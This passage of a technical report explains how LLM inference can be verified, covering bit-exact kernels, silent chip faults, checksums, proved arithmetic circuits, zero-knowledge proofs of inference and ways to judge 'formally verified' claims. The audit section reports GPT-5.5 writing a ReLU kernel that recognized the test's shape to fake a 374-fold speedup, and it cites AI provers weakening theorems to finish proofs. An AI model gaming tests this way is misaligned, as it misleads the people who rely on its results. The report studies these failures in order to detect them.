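They also built a checker that compares the order of addition in two compiled kernels. If the orders differ only by swapping the two operands of an addition, the kernels return the same bits. The checker is designed never to report a match between kernels that return different bits, though it may miss some matches. An autotuner, a program that times hundreds of versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, can use the checker to restrict its search to versions that return the same bits.

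Batch invariance does not imply correctness, since a kernel can return the same wrong answer for every batch size. It also doesn't guarantee the same result on two GPU generations, because their matrix units may add the same products differently. Even on one GPU, a driver update can change the order of addition if the driver translates PTX when a program starts. A bit-exact specification for a server therefore has to fix the kernel for each shape, the GPU generation and the machine code.

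### Chips that compute wrongly

Everything so far assumes that a chip works as designed. Some chips have defects that occasionally produce a wrong result without an error signal, a problem known as silent data corruption. In 2021, Google engineers reported finding a few defective processor cores per several thousand servers. Alibaba later tested more than a million processors and found faults in 3.61 of every 10,000.

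Those figures are for CPUs. For GPUs, Meta reported that silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. That is about one such interruption per 400 years of GPU running time. The true fault rate may be higher, because this count includes only faults that somebody noticed.

Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers but not the circuits that multiply them. The simplest defense is to run the computation on two chips and compare the outputs, which doubles the computation. Running it twice on the same chip is easier, but a permanent defect may produce the same error both times. If both runs use the same kernels, batch-invariant where necessary, on the same type of GPU, any difference in the bits indicates a fault. Otherwise the comparison needs a tolerance and will miss faults that change the output by less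 than that.

Checksums are much cheaper for matrix products. If $C = AB$, the sum of each column of $C$ must equal the corresponding entry of the product of $A$'s column sums with $B$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column sums of $A$ are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by $B$ gives $4\cdot5 + 6\cdot7 = 62$ and $4\cdot6 + 6\cdot8 = 72$, which are also the column sums of $C$. If a faulty chip returns 47 instead of 43, the first column of $C$ adds up to 66 instead of 62, which reveals the error. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check needs one multiplication for every 4,096 needed to compute the product.

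In integer arithmetic without overflow, the check provably detects any single wrong entry, provided the check itself runs correctly. It can miss two errors in the same column, because they can cancel. In floating point, the two sides differ slightly even when the chip works correctly, so the check needs a threshold at least as large as the proved rounding bound. Softmax and other operations that are not matrix products need a different check.

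### Circuits with proofs

The strongest evidence that an arithmetic unit follows its specification is a proof about the circuit's design. Interest in such proofs grew after 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly because a table in the circuit lacked five entries. It computed 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, and Intel set aside $475 million to cover the replacements. Testing alone cannot rule out such errors, because trying every pair of float32 inputs would take 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

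Researchers working for AMD used the proof assistant ACL2 to prove that the K5 processor's division program rounds correctly. David Russinoff then proved that the multiplication, division and square-root designs of AMD's Athlon were correct, and later applied similar methods to floating-point units at Arm. Intel's engineers replaced much of the usual simulation testing with proofs for the arithmetic core of the Core i7.

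For a multiplier, the theorem says that for all inputs $a$ and $b$ and every rounding mode $r$,

$$\mathrm{circuit}(a, b, r) = \mathrm{round}_r(a \cdot b),$$

with separate rules for infinities and NaNs. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware language that specifies what every part does in each clock cycle, which is too detailed for a convenient proof. In Russinoff's work at Arm, the proof therefore has two parts. A short program describes the algorithm that the circuit uses, and a proof in ACL2 shows that this program rounds correctly. An automatic tool then checks that the program and the circuit design return the same bits.

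Engineers could prove a similar theorem about a matrix unit, with the five steps above in place of $\mathrm{round}_r$. NVIDIA and AMD may already have such proofs, but outsiders cannot check them, because the circuit designs are trade secrets and the companies have not published an exact statement of what the circuits should compute. Industry standards do not provide such a statement either. Khattak and Mikaitis note that the Open Compute Project's standard for small number formats does not specify how to do arithmetic in those formats.

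A vendor could publish the statement and keep the design secret. Researchers could then use the statement as the semantics in their own proofs and test it against the chips they buy, without first reconstructing the arithmetic from experiments. They would still have to trust the vendor's proof and check individual chips for defects.

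## Proving that a single run was carried out as specified

Another approach leaves the serving program, the compiler and the GPU unverified and checks each output afterwards. The provider attaches a cryptographic proof that the output is correct for the given input. If a compiler bug, a defective chip or a dishonest operator changes the output, the provider cannot produce a valid proof for it. Unlike a proof about the program, each of these proofs covers only one run.

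Such a proof also helps a customer who cannot see which program the provider runs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user.

### What the provider proves

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint $c$ that fixes them without revealing them. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, it then proves that it knows weights $W$ with

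$$\mathrm{commit}(W) = c \quad\text{and}\quad F(W, x) = y,$$

where $F$ is a publicly specified function. A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a proof of this kind that is short, much cheaper to check than the computation is to repeat, and sent as a single message. "Zero-knowledge" means that it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the output itself reveals.

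Unlike a proof in Lean, a zkSNARK leaves a tiny chance that a false statement passes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a related system without the zero-knowledge property and bounds this chance at roughly $Q \cdot 2^{-103}$ for someone who computes $Q$ hashes while trying to forge a proof. With $2^{60}$ hashes, the chance would be about one in nine trillion.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

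The checksum in the previous section adds up the columns of $C = AB$, so it misses two errors that cancel. Random multipliers solve this problem. Take the same matrices as before,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose that a provider claims 20 and 42 in the first column of $C$ instead of 19 and 43. Both columns add up to 62. Once the provider has fixed its answer, the checker picks a random number $\rho$ and multiplies the first row by $1-\rho$ and the second by $\rho$ before adding them. With $\rho = 3$, the multipliers are −2 and 3:

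$$(-2,\,3)\,A = (7,\,8), \qquad (7,\,8)\,B = (91,\,106).$$

The correct first column gives $-2\cdot19 + 3\cdot43 = 91$, as it should, while the false one gives 86. Only one value of $\rho$ would make these two errors cancel. Computing the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million.

A customer cannot run even this check, because it requires reading the weights. The sumcheck protocol avoids that. The checker also picks random multipliers for the columns, say −1 and 2, which reduces the claim about $C$ to the single number $-91 + 2\cdot106 = 121$. Applying them to $B$ gives the column $(7, 9)$, so the claim becomes

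$$7\cdot7 + 8\cdot9 = 121.$$

To prove this, the provider draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line $7+t$ gives 7 and 8 at $t=0$ and $t=1$, and $7+2t$ gives 7 and 9. The provider sends the product of the two lines,

$$g(t) = (7+t)(7+2t) = 49 + 21t + 2t^2.$$

The checker confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121$ and picks a random $t$, say 10, where $g(10) = 459$. The provider then only has to show that the lines have the values 17 and 27 at $t = 10$, since $17\cdot27 = 459$. Each value is a weighted sum of the entries of one matrix, and the provider can prove it from a commitment to that matrix without sending the matrix. A false polynomial would agree with the true one at two points at most, so a random $t$ would almost certainly expose it.

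When a sum has more terms, each round of this exchange halves their number, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds. Some systems chain such checks through a whole network, layer by layer (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). The provider can compute the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, instead of waiting for a checker to send them. The checker later computes the same hashes.

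Softmax and similar functions take many operations to express as sums and products, so the provider instead proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table. One common method encodes each pair as a number $a$, adds up $1/(Z-a)$ for a random $Z$, and compares the total with a similar sum over the table. These systems calculate modulo a prime $p$, so $p$ copies of the same wrong entry would add up to $p/(Z-a) = 0$ and go undetected. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and proving 4,096 tokens takes 108 billion lookups, enough for a wrong entry to appear $p$ times. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most $2^{30}$ and checks each group against the table.

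### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a zkSNARK prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters, but the prover's work grows with the roughly 17 billion used for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference with vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

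The prover reaches this speed by working on 24 requests at once, which takes almost four minutes. For a single request, the rate falls to 17 tokens per second (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so the proof takes about a minute and would usually arrive well after the answer.

The rate of 110 tokens per second also counts the tokens the model reads. Solberg, who developed a competing system, notes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 proofs therefore confirms 24 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser test than whether each was the model's top choice.

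The table compares FlashProve with Sable and two other systems that Xia and colleagues list. zkLLM is a research system from 2024, and Attestable is a start-up.

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens per second | Size of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion in use | H100 | 111 | 18.78 MB |
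| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 141 MB |

These systems prove different things on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, but it is larger and does not hide the weights. Anyone with about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model, so Solberg recommends the system only for models with public weights. Sable's overhead is about 90 times the running time of a fast 8-bit version of the same model, which is similar to FlashProve's. At public GPU prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

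### The part proved in Lean

FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that its protocol has three properties: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that the checker accepts an honest provider's proof. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted.

These theorems concern a mathematical description of the protocol, but customers need a program that checks proofs. The release contains two. One is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, but it is slow. The other is written in C++ and meant for daily use. Nobody has proved it correct, but it agreed with the Lean program on every test proof. In a dispute, one could run the Lean program on the proof in question.

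According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. People have to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code, and the release includes an interactive visualizer to help.

The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. This does not weaken soundness, since the checker rejects false statements whatever program the provider used. But a bug in it could make an honest provider's proofs fail, or leak information about the weights, because secrecy depends on what the provider sends.

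### Integers instead of floating point

FlashProve and Sable both replace the network with an integer version. They check a matrix product using the identity $r(AB) = (rA)B$, where $r$ is a row of random multipliers. As with the checksum in the previous section, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly, and because the check works modulo a prime, the multipliers can turn that slight difference into any number.

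A proof could instead encode every rounding step, but it would then need constraints for individual additions, whereas one sumcheck now covers a whole matrix multiplication. It would also have to fix the order of addition and, for a matrix unit, describe how the GPU generation in use drops low-order bits.

Sable's integer function is a quantized network of the kind described earlier, with exact sums of 8-bit products, fixed rounding rules and a table of correctly rounded exponentials. The design must also keep every number small enough that no two possible values are equal modulo the prime $p$. Otherwise a provider could pass off one value as another, such as $p + 5$ as 5. The sums in Sable's linear layers stay below $2^{29}$, and its prime is close to $2^{31}$.

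The integer function differs from the one most users are served. FlashProve starts from a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights, and its top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 differed at 13.7% of positions.

Suppose a provider answers users with the 16-bit program and later tries to prove each answer with the integer function. If mismatches occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match at every token. Mismatches are probably rarer in text the model wrote itself, where its top choice tends to be clearer, but long answers would still often fail. A looser criterion would accept more answers from honest providers, but it would also accept some tokens that the integer function would not have produced.

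Solberg solves this by serving the integer function itself, so every run gives the same bits, whatever the batch size. Sable's serving program generated 27.5 tokens per second for a single user, slightly more than the 25.3 of an 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 users, it reached 79% of the floating-point version's speed and took much longer to process the prompts.

Accuracy also falls. The next table compares three versions of Qwen2.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

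| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 5.151 | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.186 | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integers | 5.580 | 81.8% | 88.0% |

About a third of the loss in perplexity comes from storing attention's queries and keys, the numbers from which it computes its scores, in 8 bits. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits would recover that third but make proving take 30% to 68% longer.

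Attestable also uses integers for its matrix products and calls this limitation temporary, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports. A proof about the floating-point program that most providers run would need a different method or much more computation.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The commitment identifies a set of weights, not a product name. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files. If the weights are secret, a customer learns only that the answers came from the committed weights. An outside evaluator could demand proofs during testing and publish the commitment, so customers could compare it with the one they receive.

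Language models usually choose each token at random according to the computed probabilities. FlashProve does not check this choice, so a provider could pick among likely tokens in a biased way. Sable computes the random numbers from a value that the customer supplies and proves that each token follows from them. It also proves that the answer ended according to the stopping rules, whereas FlashProve accepts a truncated answer as a complete, shorter one.

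Both systems prove statements about a specific sequence of tokens. If the provider puts hidden instructions before the customer's prompt, the proof is about the longer sequence, and the customer must see all of it to know what input the model received. No proof can force a provider to answer. If $F$ contains a mistake, a valid proof certifies the mistaken result, as with a verified program.

### Rerunning the model, or trusting the chip

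Anyone who has the weights can check a run by running the model again. The checker already has the full answer and can process all its tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Checking therefore takes at most about as much computation as another run, instead of 70 or more runs. This also works for floating-point programs, provided the comparison allows for differences between GPUs and kernels. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the network, and the checker compares it with the numbers from its own run.

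Such a comparison gives only statistical evidence. For example, a provider could choose either of two nearly tied tokens without being detected. The comparison can be exact if the hardware is identical and the order of addition is fixed. Several providers can then run the same request, and if two disagree, a referee finds the first step where their results differ and recomputes only that step. This works as long as at least one provider is honest.

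Hardware attestation avoids a second run. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer hashes the software loaded on it and signs the hash. The customer then compares this hash with that of the expected program. The program can use ordinary floating-point kernels and runs at nearly full speed. But as Xia and colleagues point out, the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the protected part of the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can also sign a false report.

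Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct. For example, a chip can sign the hash of a kernel that has a data race. The proofs in the earlier sections show that a kernel is correct, but not that a provider is running it. A provider could combine the two by publishing the hash of a verified program and letting customers check it against the chip's report.

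## Judging a claim that inference is verified

A company that says its inference is formally verified may have a proof about only one kernel, one compiler rewrite or a mathematical model of the program, so the claim can be false even if the proof is correct. Judging the claim requires finding the theorem behind it, working out what the theorem covers, and comparing that with the system in use.

### Six questions about one attention kernel

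Suppose a company runs a document classifier on B200 GPUs and announces that its attention kernel is "formally verified". The table lists six questions to ask, in order, with answers from the company's files. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value arrays.

| Question | What the files contain | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which artifact did they prove? | a PTX file, compiled from Triton code for the H100 | `ptxas` and the chip are outside the proof |
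| Against which specification? | $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\mathsf T}/\sqrt{128})\,V$, written in Lean | this is the operation the classifier needs |
| Over which numbers? | 16-bit inputs and float32 sums, with each output within 0.05 of the exact value | two correct runs may differ |
| For which shapes and inputs? | a multiple of 128 positions, up to 8,192, and inputs between −1 and 1 | most documents have other lengths |
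| Trusting which axioms and solvers? | Lean's standard axioms, an assumed error bound for the GPU's exponential, and one answer from cvc5 | two assumptions need checking |
| What ties the proved artifact to the deployed one? | a hash of the PTX file, but the servers compile the Triton code again for the B200 | the servers run a different program |

The evidence supports this sentence:

> The PTX file with the published hash, run on an H100, returns every output within 0.05 of the exact attention formula when inputs are between −1 and 1 and the number of positions is a multiple of 128 up to 8,192. This assumes that the bound on the exponential, cvc5's answer, Lean's proof checker, the model of PTX, `ptxas` and the GPU are correct.

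The proof doesn't cover the classifier, because nothing connects the verified file to the program on the servers. A customer should therefore reject the company's announcement as it stands. To support the claim, the company could verify the PTX for the B200 and install machine code built from that exact file.

Real projects leave similar gaps. FlashProve's protocol is proved, for example, but the C++ checker meant for daily use is not. The word "verified" is even less informative when it describes a whole library. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code, and Cryspen replied with an article about the strengths and limits of formal verification. A customer should ask which functions have proofs and what those proofs show.

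### Preconditions that deployment violates

The classifier can meet the condition on length by padding each document with zeros, but this can make its answers wrong. For example, a document with 100 positions might be padded to 128 and have attention scores that are all 0. The padded positions also score 0, because their keys are all zeros, so softmax gives all 128 positions the same weight. The 28 padded positions take 22% of the weight and contribute nothing, which shrinks every output to 78% of its correct value. The theorem still holds because the kernel computed the formula correctly for the padded input, but the specification should have included the true length.

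An engineer can check whether the theorem covers real requests by recording their shapes and value ranges and comparing them with the theorem's preconditions. A run-time check can then send any request that doesn't meet the preconditions to another kernel or stop with an error.

A theorem is true but useless if its preconditions are impossible to meet. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of language models that translate mathematics into Lean. The model received the deliberately false step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). Its translation made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so Lean can prove the false step.

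A simple safeguard is to ask for one concrete input that meets every precondition, preferably a recorded request. Koska and colleagues took a similar precaution by proving that every permitted launch of their kernels has at least one complete run.

### Specifications copied from the code

If someone writes the specification by reading the kernel, they can copy a mistake from the kernel into the specification, as in ProofWright's printed ReLU example. Working through a small case by hand can reveal such a mistake. A reviewer should derive the specification from the model's published formula or PyTorch code, then run both on small inputs.

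A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that every output be finite, a kernel that always returns 7 satisfies it. One test is to plant errors in the kernel, such as leaving out the division by $\sqrt{128}$ or skipping the last position, and run the verifier again. If it accepts a faulty version, the specification is too weak. A rejection is weaker evidence that the specification is strong enough, since a proof can also fail after a harmless change. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) uses this method, called mutation analysis, to measure how many faults the usual tests of GPU kernels catch.

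### Tolerances too wide to matter

KernelBench, the collection of GPU programming tasks described earlier, contains a softmax test that a kernel can pass by writing zeros. Martínez and Sorensen explain that the test allows an error of 0.0001, which is larger than any correct output. Each row of the input has 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the outputs for a row add up to 1, so a typical output is about 0.0000025 and none can exceed $e/393{,}216$, or about 0.000007. The test also accepted a kernel with a missing barrier, one that skipped half the outputs, and one that stored every value one place too far to the right.

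A proof that covered all inputs with the same tolerance would reject the kernel that writes zeros, because softmax outputs can be close to 1 for other rows. But it would still guarantee nothing useful for rows like those in the test. The theorem about the invented attention kernel has the same weakness. If 8,192 positions have equal scores and their values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a typical output is about 0.006. The theorem allows an error of 0.05, so the kernel could return zero instead.

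To judge whether an error bound is tight enough to be meaningful, a reader can compute the exact formula on recorded inputs and compare the tolerance with the size of the outputs. The reader can also test whether a trivial program, such as one that returns zeros or copies its input, would satisfy the bound on those inputs.

### Unproved axioms

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For the invented kernel, it might return:

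```
#print axioms attention_correct

'attention_correct' depends on axioms:
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, ex2_error, cvc5_indices]
```

The first three are Lean's standard axioms, which ordinary mathematical proofs also use. The company added the other two. `ex2_error` is the assumed bound on the error of the GPU's exponential instruction. That instruction takes one float32 number, so the company could test the bound on all 4.3 billion inputs for its chip. `cvc5_indices` records the cvc5 solver's answer to a question about array positions. If cvc5 also produced a proof of that answer, Lean could check it and the axiom would no longer be needed.

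In the output of Lean's `#print axioms` command, an entry called `sorryAx` means that someone left a step unproved. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. For F*, one can search the files for `admit`.

The axiom list doesn't show assumptions written as conditions of the theorem. A theorem that begins "if the GPU's addition agrees with IEEE32Exec" needs no axiom for that claim, but the user still has to establish it. A reviewer therefore has to read the full statement and the definitions it uses.

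A proof can be far too long to read. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Reviewers needed to know only that the proof uses the three standard axioms and that the theorem matches the statement already in Mathlib. A tool called comparator automates this kind of check. Given a statement and a list of permitted axioms, it checks that the submitted proof establishes the statement using only those axioms. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes comparator as becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. But comparator needs a trusted statement to start from. Mathlib already has one for Fermat's theorem, but someone has to write one for each attention kernel.

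### What stricter tests found

The alternative to a proof is usually a test, and recent audits show how much ordinary tests of GPU kernels miss. In the August 2026 audit mentioned in the first section, Shah and Shrestha examined kernels that a language-model system had written in Triton to replace PyTorch operations. The published collection doesn't record whether each kernel was correct, so they counted a kernel as accepted if the system had recorded a speedup for it. Removing unsuitable cases left 2,638 kernels.

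| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 1,639 | 62.1% |
| Broken beyond any tolerance argument | 1,043 | 39.5% |
| Broken beyond any tolerance argument, ignoring the NaN and infinity test | 229 | 8.7% |

Most of the 39.5% therefore comes from a single test, which puts NaNs and infinities in the input and checks whether they appear in the right places in the output. A programmer might never have meant to support such inputs, but Shah and Shrestha count these failures because each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module that passes NaNs on. The 8.7% figure is more relevant to someone who knows that NaNs never occur.

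Some of the other faults are serious under any interpretation. One matrix-multiplication kernel returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result. A normalization kernel returned NaN when all its inputs were ordinary numbers around a million.

KernelBench's standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the audit rejected and rejected only 14 that the audit accepted. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, eight wrong only under a strict tolerance, and seven outside the audit's scope. A separate check of 213 CUDA kernels from another system was more reassuring. Not counting differences in precision, 43 failed, mostly because they broke at other shapes, and only one gave wrong values at the original shape.

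Language models can also learn what a test looks for. KernelBench's inputs are usually between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that recognized the test's shape and returned the input unchanged, for a reported 374-fold speedup. They added tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the −1 test exposes this trick.

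With those tests and a faster PyTorch baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster baseline accounts for most of that drop. *Measuring the Checker* found that the new tests cannot expose whole families of shape and indexing errors because they leave the shapes unchanged. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes such errors, including some in kernels that assume a particular block size and fail at any other.

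Fountoulakis and colleagues tested the five highest-ranked entries from each of four public competitions for matrix-decomposition kernels. All 20 had passed the tests that determined their scores, but 18 failed on further inputs.

In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) audited the tests themselves by running six existing validators on 716 kernels and checking the verdicts against three requirements: correct outputs, no forbidden calls to library routines, and honest timing. Depending on the validator, 51.7% to 66.9% of the kernels that it accepted and the audit could decide failed at least one requirement. A kernel could fail on library calls or timing alone, and the collection included deliberately constructed examples, so these percentages are not rates of wrong output.

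The validators also rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit. Martínez and Sorensen show how a sound kernel can fail a test. Five matrix products written in Triton exceeded KernelBench's tolerance because Triton by default rounds float32 inputs to 10 fraction bits before multiplying them. All five passed when set to use full precision.

Stricter checking leaves fewer kernels to use. KernelAudit approved a kernel for only 62 of 232 tasks (26.7%). Reviewers checked 61 of those kernels and found 60 clean and one unsafe. The other validators approved kernels for 40.1% to 90.5% of the tasks, but 15.1% to 40.5% of the kernels they chose were unsafe. Even a pass from KernelAudit means only that it detected no violation in what it examined.

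A proof that covers all inputs would have stopped the ReLU trick, because the kernel returns −1 for −1 and the specification requires 0. It would also catch a kernel that behaves normally except when a secret value appears in the input, which a test has almost no chance of finding. But a test runs the deployed program on the deployed chip, so it exercises everything in the proof's trusted base. *RESOLVE* hashes all of memory after its runs, not just the output, which can reveal stray writes. For the invented classifier, tests on the B200 with real document lengths would probably expose the padding error within minutes.

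### Who writes the specification when AI writes the proof

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, and AI has changed that. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again, so its mistakes do no harm.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied this idea on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes.

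The specifications came from existing tests, each of which runs a program on many inputs. The corresponding theorem is that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 such tests and hold within a model of Linux and of RISC-V, an openly documented processor design.

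The OSS-Fuzz proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the average at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Koska and colleagues needed about 75 lines per instruction for their GPU kernels, but they proved that the outputs are correct, which is much more than proving the absence of crashes. The OSS-Fuzz theorems cover only crashes, so a library that returns the wrong answer and exits normally satisfies them.

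The proved programs also differ from the ones most people run. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different C library, glibc. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the glibc version used on Leip's x86 processor. Leip's team has since proved a security property for a complete x86 program, but only under assumptions such as that the program runs on one specific processor model and that requests for memory always succeed.

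Critics of AI-written proofs mostly accept that the proofs are valid, but they doubt the definitions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, they raised two objections to a looser practice, in which a language model reads a program, writes its own model of the program in Lean, and proves theorems about that model.

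A formal model may not match the code it is meant to describe. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement, it produced essentially the description in the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. An AI asked to verify a FlashAttention kernel could make the same mistake by writing down textbook attention and proving theorems about that. Tolmach and Klaus recommend producing the model from the code with a translator that follows fixed rules, or at least running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

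They also object that the specification may not express what people want. An AI rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. In one study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

The 123-library project largely avoids both problems. Its theorems are about the compiled code, so no language model had to summarize the program, and its specifications come from tests that people already used. But this works because "does not crash" means much the same for every program, whereas someone has to specify correct output separately for each one.

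Keles is optimistic about formal verification but thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they proved about which program. Keles also points out that even proofs about compiled code rely on a large model of the processor and of Linux, and that this model needs its own validation.

GPU kernels are easier to specify than most software because tensor operations have short mathematical definitions. Martínez and Sorensen argue that a person can review such a specification once and reuse it for many kernels. TensorLean's specifications average about 69 lines per compiled kernel, short enough for a reviewer to read in an afternoon. A complete inference server is harder to specify. It also pads inputs, groups requests into batches, chooses tokens at random and decides when to stop, and no standard formula defines how all of this should work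 together.
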